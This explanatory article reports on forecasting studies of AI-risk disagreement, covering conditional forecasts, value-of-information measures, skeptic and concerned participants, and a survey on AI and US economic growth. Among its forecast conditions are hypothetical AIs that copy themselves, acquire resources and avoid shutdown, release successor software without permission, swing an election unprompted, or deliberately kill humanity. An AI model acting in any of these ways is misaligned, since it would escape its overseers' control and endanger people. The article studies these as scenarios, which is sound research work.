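| Blake's estimate of the risk | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% | |
| Yael's estimate of the risk | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% | |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 |
| Disagreement (logarithmic) | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 | 0.466 |

The VOD is 0.493 minus 0.466, or about 0.026. A condition can at most remove the whole disagreement, so we divide the VOD by 0.493 to get the percentage of maximum, 5.35%. For Alice and Bob, the invented pair who disagreed about economic growth, that percentage is 99.3%. A condition is convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if its VOD is negative.

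Blake and Yael would disagree more if testers found the dangerous abilities and less if they didn't. The condition is convergent overall because the compromise forecast gives the second outcome a much higher probability, and because Yael would be less worried in that case.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the expected gap is 21.48 percentage points, a reduction of about 1.2 points. But weighting the two gaps in the table by 22.17% and 77.83% gives 21.7, a reduction of about 1.0 points, or 4.6%. Taking 5.35% off 22.7 gives roughly the published figure, but that percentage was calculated on the logarithmic scale, while the gap is measured in points. The difference is small, and at least 94% of the gap remains either way. For other conditions the results could differ by more, so calculating the gap directly in points is safer.

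Splitting the gap into a forecast part and a conditional part attributed 0.9 points to Blake and Yael's different forecasts of the finding. This is close to the reduction of 1.0 points, and the two numbers differ only because we used the geometric mean of the forecasts as the compromise. With the plain average (23.25%), the expected reduction would exactly equal the forecast part, as long as the same person has the higher estimate in both cases.

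Yael, who forecasts 31.5%, should still expect a gap of 22.7 points, because Yael's present estimate is already the average of where Yael might end up. Blake, who forecasts 15%, should expect a gap of 20.9 points. Almost all of the expected convergence therefore comes from Blake's view that testers probably won't find these abilities and that Yael will be reassured.

In general, two people who agree on how likely C is can't have a positive VOD. Each person's future estimates average out to their present one, so if they use the same weights, the average gap can't be smaller than today's. Nadia and Tom, who both gave an accident a 30% chance, have an expected gap equal to their present 19.7 points. On the logarithmic scale, their VOD is about −2% of maximum. So if a condition is convergent, the two people must disagree about how likely it is, but we have to look at their conditionals to find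 out why a condition isn't convergent.

The choice of compromise forecast can matter a lot, as it does for Riley and Claire, who were asked about alignment researchers becoming less worried. Riley's forecast was 20% and Claire's was 1%. The plain average is 10.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.8%, much closer to Claire's forecast. Only Riley would be reassured by the news, so the less likely we consider it, the wider the gap we should expect. At 4.8%, the expected gap grows from 30 points to almost 33, and the VOD is −10.3% of maximum. At Riley's own 20%, the expected gap stays at 30 points.

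Rosenberg and colleagues suggest another use for disagreements about C. They calculate how much one side expects the other to learn by combining the first side's forecasts of a condition with the second side's divergences. Kim gave the testers' finding a 0.1% chance and so expects to learn 0.0001 from the answer. Yael thinks the finding is 315 times as likely and so should expect Kim to learn about 0.031, roughly 300 times as much. The researchers see a large difference like this as an opportunity for one person to bet that the other will be more surprised than that person expects. Kim and Yael could settle such a bet in 2030, without waiting to find out who was right about 2100.

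## What the test found for existential catastrophe and for economic growth

The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional forecasts in two studies of disagreement about AI, one in 2023 on existential catastrophe and one in 2026 on how AI will affect the US economy. In both, people disagreed about which events would happen, but disagreed much more about what would follow from them.

### Eight weeks of discussion

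Rosenberg and colleagues ran the 2023 study in April and May as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all from the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organizers found them first through staff at Open Philanthropy and then through a wider search.

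The skeptics began by reading the case for concern, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two tried to summarize each other's views and then looked for conditions that might explain their disagreement. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four for longer ones. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

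By the end, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The discussions accounted for little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and the news that spring was full of proposals to regulate AI. A fourth had learned more about how often species have died out since humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

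The groups disagreed about whether AI would cause mass death, not only about whether a few people would survive it. The organizers also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The ratio between these medians is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points is larger.

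The organizers later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

### The most telling conditions

The table gives each group's median answers for five conditions, all of which resolve by 2030. The medians in the same row can come from different people.

| Condition | Group | Chance of condition | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
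|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 23.8% |
| | Skeptics | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| | Skeptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
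| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
| | Skeptics | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |

The two groups agree about how likely it is that alignment will be solved, but only the concerned group would find a solution reassuring. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether alignment had been solved, which may be one reason a solution wouldn't reassure the skeptics. A war between major powers would also make the concerned group far more worried, but the skeptics' median forecast would still be only 0.2%.

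Among the conditions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The condition about alignment researchers had a value of information of 2.4% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic. For the condition about superforecasters, the value was 1.15% for the median skeptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating such a change of mind as evidence rather than planning to defer to their peers. If so, these conditions show whose judgment a participant trusts, but not what evidence would change that judgment.

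The groups' other top conditions had little in common. The concerned group found conditions about alignment, dangerous abilities and war most informative. The skeptics' second most informative condition was whether a panel of superforecasters would be more than 90% confident that a technology capable of killing everyone would exist by 2100. It scored 0.45% for the median skeptic and zero for the median concerned participant. This fits many skeptics' argument that killing every human is very hard, even for an AI with that goal.

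Individuals expected to learn more from their own best condition than these medians suggest. That condition was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. These figures are probably too high, because many of the answers were rough ten-minute guesses, and picking the highest of more than 30 rough numbers for each person tends to select overestimates.

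Six conditions were worth nothing to the median member of either group:

- AI systems write five published review articles and five apps that reach Apple's top ten.
- The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.
- Four peer-reviewed papers show AI models with different goals seeking the same things, such as resources.
- At least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other experts agree that most intelligent agents would seek such things.
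- Supporters of one US party are at least twice as likely as supporters of the other to call AI a top priority.
- The US government requires testing of AI systems before their release.

Several of these conditions come up often in public arguments about AI. More than half of each group saw little connection between economic growth and catastrophe, partly because 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, since the US economy grew that fast in the late 1990s without AI. At least 11 other conditions were also uninformative to the median skeptic, compared with only one other for the median concerned participant.

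### Why some conditions unite and others divide

Pairing each skeptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. The finding of dangerous abilities was the most convergent condition for 49 of them, and no other condition ranked first for more than seven. The organizers asked about this finding in both a quick version and a longer one, which gave it two chances to rank first, but the longer version alone ranked first for 33 pairs.

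Even if testers found these abilities, the median skeptic would put the risk at only 1%, so the finding wouldn't bring the skeptics into agreement with the concerned group. The median skeptic also gave the finding only a 1% chance, while the concerned group's median was 25%. The institute's compromise between those two forecasts would be about 5.5%, so almost 95% of the weight goes to futures in which testers don't find the abilities. In those futures, the skeptics' risk forecast stays the same and the concerned group's falls slightly, to about 23%, because AI will have improved for years without becoming dangerous in this way. The expected convergence is therefore small, about 5% for Blake and Yael, the median pair.

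The condition about alignment researchers was the most divergent, with a median value of discrimination of −10.3%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates at all if the researchers became less worried. Gus, a skeptic, said that these researchers think very differently and that a change of mind would matter only if the reasons for it were good. The concerned group would be greatly reassured, but as with Riley and Claire, most of the probability is on futures in which the researchers are still worried. In those futures the concerned group's median is 32%, so the gap between the groups widens.

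These two results have the same cause. When the skeptics don't change their estimate, the expected gap depends only on the concerned group's expected estimate. Concerned participants expect good and bad news to balance out, but the compromise forecast assigns a lower probability than they do to any event that the skeptics consider unlikely. This lowers the concerned group's expected estimate if the event would be alarming, so the two sides converge, and raises it if the event would be reassuring, so they diverge.

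The skeptics expected less change of almost every kind by 2030. Their median forecast was lower than the concerned group's for 30 of the 37 conditions, including both good and bad news. They gave lower probabilities to dangerous abilities, and also to an international pause in AI development, a collapse in AI investment and required testing. Judging by the concerned group's medians, all ten of the most convergent conditions would be bad news, and eight of the ten most divergent would be good news. The ranking of convergent conditions therefore partly reflects a general difference in how much change the two groups expected.

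Some pairs would converge much more than the median pair. Riley, a member of the concerned group, put the risk at 30% and gave the testers' finding a 55% chance. Riley's estimate would rise to 35% after such a finding and fall to about 24% without one. Flint, a skeptic, put the risk at 1.1%, gave the finding a 1% chance and would hardly move either way. By the institute's measure, learning whether the testers made the finding should remove 23% of their disagreement. The gap between their estimates should shrink from 28.9 percentage points to about 23.9. If the compromise were a plain average of their forecasts, the gap would shrink by only about 3 points, so this result depends heavily on the method. Another such pair, Pascal and Ash, should lose about 22% of their disagreement once they know whether an AI has written and released better AI software without permission.

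### Four explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the dispute: that the two sides don't understand each other, that they expect different things by 2030, that they expect different things later, and that they have different outlooks on the world.

To test understanding, the organizers asked participants at the end of the project for each side's three best arguments. The summaries mostly matched what the other side said about itself. For example, concerned participants correctly reported that skeptics think extinction would require many unlikely steps and that the case for AI risk has little evidence behind it. The report calls this "moderate" evidence against the first explanation in one place and "strong" in another. Moderate seems right, because people can recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it persuasive, and three concerned participants and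 one skeptic complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

The researchers largely reject the second explanation too. They estimate that any one condition resolving by 2030 could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement.

The results gave more support to the third explanation. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100. The median probability was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the skeptics. They disagreed about whether and when AI would then displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

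In written comments and three follow-up calls, skeptics explained why they expect such a long delay. AI may do most tasks but still need people for the rest, as with self-driving cars. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and it would be hard for an AI to control physical resources without them. People may also decide not to use the most powerful systems. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, while the median concerned participant gave 4%.

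The organizers also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years: human extinction caused by AI, a fall of at least half in the world's population, and a drop in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

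(The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians of separate answers don't have to add up.)

The groups' forecasts for a wider range of harms over a thousand years, at 40% and 30%, are much closer than their forecasts for existential catastrophe by 2100. Widening the range of harms but still stopping at 2100 reduces the ratio between the groups from well over 100 to less than 5, but increases the gap from about 20 percentage points to 27. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces the gap to 10 points. So the skeptics do see a risk of serious harm from AI, but they place much of it after 2100.

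This is weaker evidence than a conditional forecast would be, because two people can give similar totals for different reasons and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years. At least three-quarters of the concerned participants still thought humanity less likely to escape all these harms than the median skeptic did. The remaining disagreement about the period before 2100 was mostly over AI causing extinction without any person intending it. The concerned group's median forecasts were 12% for an AI deliberately killing everyone and 3% for an AI doing so by accident, compared with the skeptics' 0.02% and 0.01%. The medians were much closer for people using AI to cause extinction, at 0.5% and 0.03%.

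Participants' comments also suggested differences in outlook that aren't specific to AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future usually turn out wrong. The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several steps, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to other species. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics applied this to the claim that humanity will die out after surviving for so long, and the concerned group to the claim that humanity will survive alongside something smarter.

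Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that the two sides also calculated the risk differently. Skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. With four independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the first method gives an extinction risk of about 6% and the second gives about 94%. People who reason in the same way can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome they treat as the default.

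The researchers think these differences in outlook are real but can't say where they come from. They suggest professional training, personality and social pressure as possible sources, and note that the skeptics were more likely to meet deadlines. They also cite the groups' distrust of each other's experts. They argue that if the dispute were only about facts concerning AI, learning a new fact should change people's minds. But they asked almost entirely about facts that people will know by 2030, and the facts that divide the groups may not be known until later.

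### How far to trust the results

The participants don't represent everyone who holds their views, because the organizers picked them for disagreeing and for explaining themselves well. The skeptics had also spent months in the 2022 tournament and still put the risk of extinction below 1%, so earlier arguments had already failed to persuade them. We can therefore learn little from the study about how someone new to the subject would respond.

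With at most 11 answers from each group, many of the rankings are unreliable. The researchers checked how much the order of the conditions depended on chance and found that only a few, including the concerned group's top conditions, were clearly better than others. Members of the same group also disagreed. If testers found dangerous abilities, some concerned participants would worry more because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than they expected, while others would be glad that testers had caught it in time. The researchers conclude that they were measuring many sets of views about AI risk rather than two.

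Forecasters considered each condition separately, so we don't know what they would think after several alarming events. These events would probably occur together. For example, an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown is more likely to exist in a world where AI also writes its own successors. A skeptic who would barely react to either event might react strongly to both.

The researchers had hoped to find better conditions, and they invite others to look for some. They also suggest that when people disagree a lot, there may be no single question that would bring them much closer, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This may often be true, but it isn't logically necessary. Alice and Bob, the invented pair, are 39 points apart on extinction. Learning one fact about economic growth would close nearly all of that gap, but they can stay far apart as long as nobody knows it.

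### Very fast growth as evidence about risk

The real participants also considered economic growth, but their answers were very different from Alice and Bob's. They estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The concerned group's forecasts ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 43%. The skeptics' ranged from 0.1% to 11.2%, with a median of 2%.

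Such growth would have been an excellent condition if the forecasters had agreed about what it would mean, but they disagreed even within their own groups.

| Effect of growth above 15% | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Would raise their estimate | 5 | 5 |
| Would lower their estimate | 6 | 2 |
| No change | 0 | 4 |

The disagreement is partly about what else would be true in a world with such growth. Everyone imagined very powerful AI. Stella, a concerned participant, thought people must have found a way to control it, because otherwise it couldn't produce growth on that scale. Others thought that AI capable of transforming the economy would soon be able to do great harm. We could separate these views by adding another condition, such as whether AI systems in the fast-growing economy reliably follow instructions.

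Growth was the most informative condition in the study for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum for the median participant, compared with 0.02% for the median skeptic. The condition was also divergent, with a median value of discrimination of −5.3%. Most of the concerned group would find such growth reassuring, and the skeptics don't expect it to happen.

We can roughly estimate how much of the dispute comes from different growth forecasts by treating each group's medians as one person's answers. The concerned group would then put the risk of existential catastrophe at 26% with very fast growth and about 20% without it, and the skeptics would put it at 0.5% and 0.1%. On those figures, the 41-point disagreement about the probability of very fast growth accounts for only 1.4 of the 22 points between the groups' forecasts of catastrophe, or about 6%.

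### Forecasts for the US economy

Karger and colleagues applied the same approach to economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave overall forecasts for the US economy, then forecasts conditional on each of three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030.

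In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all five-day jobs of this kind, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks, and can complete years of research in months or days. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would use it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

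The table shows the groups' median forecasts, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is now about 62%.

| Group | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario | Participation, 2050 | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
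| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Because growth compounds, the economists' forecasts imply that an extra percentage point a year in the rapid scenario would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. But such growth would have precedents in the decades after the Second World War, and every group's median is far below 15%. The economists' main reason for not forecasting faster growth was that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

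These forecasts don't directly contradict the concerned group's 43% chance of very fast growth. That question asked about world growth in any single year up to 2070, while this survey asked about average US growth over five-year periods. Respondents also gave a rate that they thought growth had only a 10% chance of exceeding. Among AI experts, the median rate for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario was 9.3%, so many of them took growth well outside historical experience seriously.

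Conditional forecasts can easily turn into claims about causes. Economists forecast that labor force participation in 2050 would be 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. Karger and colleagues use the difference to estimate that rapid AI progress would result in about 10 million fewer jobs. But they warn that the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways too, so AI might not cause the whole difference.

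### Disagreement about progress and about its effects

In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. On this view, a skeptical economist and an optimistic engineer would make similar economic forecasts if they assumed the same AI capabilities. The survey can test this because respondents estimated the probability of each scenario and the economic results under it.

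Karger and colleagues first turned each person's low, middle and high forecasts into a full range of possible outcomes, both overall and for the rapid scenario. From these they worked out the implied range for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They discarded 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the implied range was impossible.

If you chose a scenario at random according to the economists' probabilities, then an economist, then an outcome from that economist's range, the results would vary for three reasons. Each economist is unsure what will happen, economists disagree about what follows from a given scenario, and they disagree about which scenario is likely. The table shows how much of the variation comes from each.

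| Forecast | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth inequality, 2030 | 85.7% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Wealth inequality, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

For growth in 2030, the economists' disagreement about the effects of AI progress is more than 50 times as large as their disagreement about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. This difference matters little to their growth forecasts, because even rapid progress would raise the typical forecast by less than a percentage point. Most of the variation comes from uncertainty about the future that would remain even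 if every economist held the same view.

The method probably understates disagreement about progress, because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, and economists were most divided between those two. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and a quarter gave it at least 60%. The calculation counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. This error is too small to reverse the result. The median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so moving 43 points of probability (the gap between 17% and 60%) from one to the other would change someone's overall forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point. The middle half of the economists' forecasts covered a full percentage point.

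Some of the apparent disagreement about AI's effects may also come from people picturing different AI under the same description. Karger and colleagues think this contributed little, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They acknowledge that the survey may have missed the people who expect the most extreme progress. Cunningham could still be right about the dispute between those people and everyone else.

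In February 2026, the institute put similar questions to a second group, its regular panel of experts. The panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were about the same. This is some evidence that beliefs about progress have little influence on forecasts of growth.

The survey also found a disagreement that the forecasts don't explain. Economists and the public expected fairly similar growth and participation, but 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of the economists. The economists predicted that the guarantee would raise participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey, so their objection must be to something other than its effect on participation, such as its cost, its other effects, or what they think governments should do.

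## What it means when a party hardly moves

A person can be open to evidence even if none of the listed events would change their forecast much. In the 2023 study, 17 of the 37 conditions had no information value for the median skeptic. That could mean the skeptics were closed to evidence, but people can have other reasons for such answers, and a few more questions can usually distinguish them.

### Flew's question

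In *Theology & Falsification* (1950), the philosopher Antony Flew asked religious believers what would have to happen to disprove God's love or existence. He had noticed that when suffering seems incompatible with a loving God, believers qualify their claim that God loves us, for example by saying that his love isn't like human love. Flew argued that after enough qualifications, nothing could count against the claim, so it would no longer assert anything.

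A forecast of 0.1% doesn't have this problem, because an AI catastrophe before 2100 would count heavily against it. The narrower worry is that nothing people could observe before a catastrophe would make an unmoved forecaster expect one. Flew's demand for a disproof is also too strong for beliefs that come in degrees. The theologian Basil Mitchell replied to him that a believer can admit that suffering counts against God's love without treating it as decisive. A forecaster can likewise admit that an event would count against a forecast, and can say by how much.

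The philosopher R. M. Hare answered with a parable (reprinted in Flew, Hare and Mitchell 2015). A lunatic is convinced that all dons (university teachers) want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the mildest dons they can find, but he puts their kindness down to cunning. He thinks dons are just as likely to be kind if they want to murder him as if they don't, so their kindness can't change his mind. It can be reasonable to treat a single event this way. Most people, for example, wouldn't change their views about AI because of who won the World Series. The lunatic's mistake is to treat everything a don might do this way. Before calling a forecaster insulated from evidence, we would need to know their answers about many kinds of event, including some that ought to matter.

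The rules of probability also limit how much a forecaster can explain away. If an event would lower someone's estimate, its absence must raise that estimate. Ume, a concerned participant, reasoned a little like the lunatic, since a hostile AI that was clever enough would hide its abilities from testers. Ume would therefore not be reassured if testers found no dangerous abilities but, consistent with the rule, would be far less worried if they did find some. Someone who would be reassured either way would be incoherent. The 2023 study couldn't have identified such a person, because the researchers asked about only one of the two cases.

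### What would move the skeptics

Unlike the lunatic, the skeptics would raise their median estimate of the risk from 0.1% to at least 1% under four of the conditions: testers find dangerous abilities, two escalating AI disasters occur, the median superforecaster comes to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, or an AI intentionally swings a democratic election without being told to. They expected to learn little from these conditions mainly because they thought them unlikely, giving them median probabilities between 0.25% and 5%.

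The tenfold rise compares group medians, and the typical individual would move less. In their detailed analysis of the testers' finding, Rosenberg and colleagues give the median skeptic's change as a rise from 0.1% to 0.25%. Nine of the 11 skeptics would raise their estimates after such a finding, and two wouldn't change them. After the two disasters, eight would raise their estimates, two would lower them and one wouldn't change theirs.

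Some skeptics also changed their estimates during the project. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering a period in which AI systems have growing control over people but aren't yet clearly superior, which might lead to conflict. Another raised an estimate partly because people who had helped develop the technology, such as Geoffrey Hinton, were worried. Closed-minded forecasters would have ignored the argument and the opinions that prompted these changes.

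### Other reasons for not moving

A party may hardly move because the conditions resolve too early. James, a skeptic, said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time to build a superhuman AI, more time for its goals to go wrong, and a long time for it to try to kill everyone. Blake, who put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.2%, had given 4% on another platform for extinction by 2200, though that question may not have been limited to AI. If timing is the reason, a forecaster who ignores events in 2030 should respond to similar events in 2060, or give a much higher estimate for a later century.

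A forecaster may also have expected the event already, in which case its happening changes little but its absence should come as a surprise. The concerned group shows this pattern on a condition about AI's ability to write code. The group's median forecast for the condition was 65%, and its median estimate of the risk was 25% if the condition was met and 16% if it wasn't. Flint, a skeptic, also thought a condition was likely to be met, giving a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI with a robot body would be able to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. But Flint would put the risk at 1.1% whether or not this happened, so Flint considered it irrelevant to the risk.

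Sometimes a forecast hardly moves because two effects cancel out. Riley thought that a finding of dangerous abilities would make a good policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer, and didn't know which effect would be larger. A forecaster in this position could report almost no change while believing that the event matters a great deal. We could check for this by asking for one forecast in which the event leads to a strong government response and another in which it doesn't.

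The researchers may have listed the wrong events. In the study's online forum, Pascal, a concerned participant, asked Flint whether it would matter if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint agreed that it would. So did Claire, one of the most skeptical participants, who pointed out that people mostly leave ants alone but might not if getting rid of them took so few resources. None of the study's conditions covered what share of its resources an AI would need to exterminate humanity. In follow-up interviews, two skeptics named another missing event, saying they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data the way people do.

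Distrust of the judges is easier to recognize, because the forecaster should react to the same fact when it comes from someone they trust. This distrust may be why a solution to alignment wouldn't reassure the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if you think a group reasons badly now, you can easily imagine it changing its mind in 2030 for equally bad reasons.

Other forecasters give little weight to theory but a lot to demonstrations. Gus came to distrust thought experiments after spending time on them at college, and Blake thought theories about complex systems usually fail in practice. If at least 40% of a panel of biologists and other experts agreed that most intelligent agents would seek resources and self-preservation, the median skeptic would put the risk at 0.13%, compared with 0.11% if fewer did. An AI that swung an election would be a real case of the same tendency,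 and would raise the median to 1%. But the skeptics also ignored many demonstrations of skill, such as progress in robotics and mathematics, so they seem to want demonstrations of harm.

Finally, the reported number may not be the probability the person actually believes. Suppose someone believes the risk is 0.002% but never reports anything below 0.1%. If an event raised their estimate tenfold, to 0.02%, they would still report 0.1%. They would look closed to evidence even though their belief had changed. One sign of such a floor is that a person repeatedly gives the same figure for questions that should have different answers.

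### Questions for an unmoved forecaster

Each question in the table can be added to an ordinary survey of conditional forecasts.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What would the risk be if several of these alarming events had all happened? | A large rise means each event was too weak on its own |
| What if the event happened in 2060, or the outcome question ran to 2200? | A much higher estimate means the original dates were too early |
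| What would the risk be if the event didn't happen? | A fall means the forecaster already expected the event |
| What if judges you had chosen reached the same conclusion? | A change means the forecaster distrusts the original judges |
| How likely is the event if AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and how likely if it won't? | Similar answers mean the forecaster doesn't treat the event as evidence |
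| What would raise your estimate tenfold, and how likely is it? | A specific event belongs on the next list, while "nothing" suggests insulation |

Asking people how likely an event is with and without a catastrophe makes them start from the outcome and work backward. We can compare their answers with those implied by their other forecasts, since the chance of the event (C) given a catastrophe (U) is P(C) × P(U|C) / P(U). For the testers' finding, Gus's forecasts imply a 35% chance if a catastrophe is coming and about 3% if it isn't. Blake's imply 16.5% and 15%. Blake therefore thinks the finding is almost as likely without a catastrophe as with one, perhaps because a model could meet the criteria without being dangerous.

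Suppose we asked Blake how likely testers would be to find these abilities by 2030 if AI were going to destroy humanity by 2100, and Blake said 60%. To be consistent with that, Blake would have to put the risk after a finding at 0.8%, not 0.22%. We would have learned of a belief that the first set of answers missed. If Blake instead said that a test in 2030 would be almost no evidence about an AI built in 2090, we would know that the date was the problem.

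Extreme conditions are useful because they let skeptics change their forecasts by more. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give a much higher one after a likely event. But if they think a combination of disasters has only a one-in-10,000 chance, they can consistently give any risk after it, even 100%. If they still answer 0.1%, that is much more informative than the same answer after a likely event.

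In a call with Blake, Wesley, a concerned participant, tried an extreme condition that had nothing to do with AI, in which an alien species far more intelligent than humans arrives on Earth and wants a different atmosphere. If Blake thought humans would die out, they could discuss whether AI will be like the aliens, and if Blake thought humans would survive, how hard people are to kill. Blake agreed with this way of dividing the problem but didn't rule out either possibility. Blake also doubted that current safeguards were sufficient and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how a one-in-a-thousand risk followed from that.

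Blake also struggled to name an event, and compared finding one that would really matter to "pinning jello to the wall". In an earlier forum discussion, Blake had said that proof of an AI causing physical harm while pursuing resources or its own survival would make a marginal difference, and that escalating harm would make a larger but still not radical difference. Of the participants whose discussions the researchers published at length, Blake comes closest to being insulated. Yet Blake put the chance of AI killing at least 60% of humanity within five years at 1.5%, several times the figure for existential catastrophe. That estimate and the 4% for 2200 suggest that much of Blake's resistance is to the idea that AI could kill nearly everyone by 2100, rather than to the idea that it could be dangerous.

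A forecaster is probably insulated from evidence if they don't move on combined, extreme or later events, no matter who judges them, and can't name anything else that would change their forecast. The same questions should go to people who are very worried. If someone who puts the risk at 60% couldn't describe any development before a catastrophe that would bring them down to 30%, that would be just as revealing.

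### Values behind the same number

Conditional forecasts don't measure values directly, because they don't show what anyone would give up to avoid a catastrophe. To see a difference in values, we have to ask what people would do at a given probability.

Suppose a pause in AI development would halve the risk of catastrophe but sacrifice a known amount of medical and economic progress. Vera would accept that loss if the risk were above 0.5%, and Ivan only if it were above 20%. Vera thinks the risk is 1% and Ivan thinks it is 10%, so Vera supports the pause and Ivan opposes it, even though he thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely. If new evidence brought both of them to 5%, they would still disagree about the pause. The example fixes the pause's effects because otherwise the two might disagree only about whether it would work, which is a factual question.

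Blake said governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". The concerned group's median forecast for that outcome was 32%, so by this reasoning the large gap between Blake and the concerned group wouldn't matter for policy. Gus similarly said that skeptics also regard a 1% risk as high. When the researchers asked for the best arguments for concern, the skeptics were much more likely than the concerned group to mention that people should be very careful about extreme dangers, even improbable ones. Someone can accept that argument about what to do without raising their forecast.

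These comments suggest that the two sides' values are closer than their forecasts, but they don't show how close. Blake didn't mention a specific policy or its downsides. Almost everyone might think a 1% risk justifies safety testing, while a long halt to AI research might seem worthwhile at 25% but not at 1%. Participants in the study didn't choose between policies at fixed probabilities, so we don't know whether the two groups would have chosen differently.

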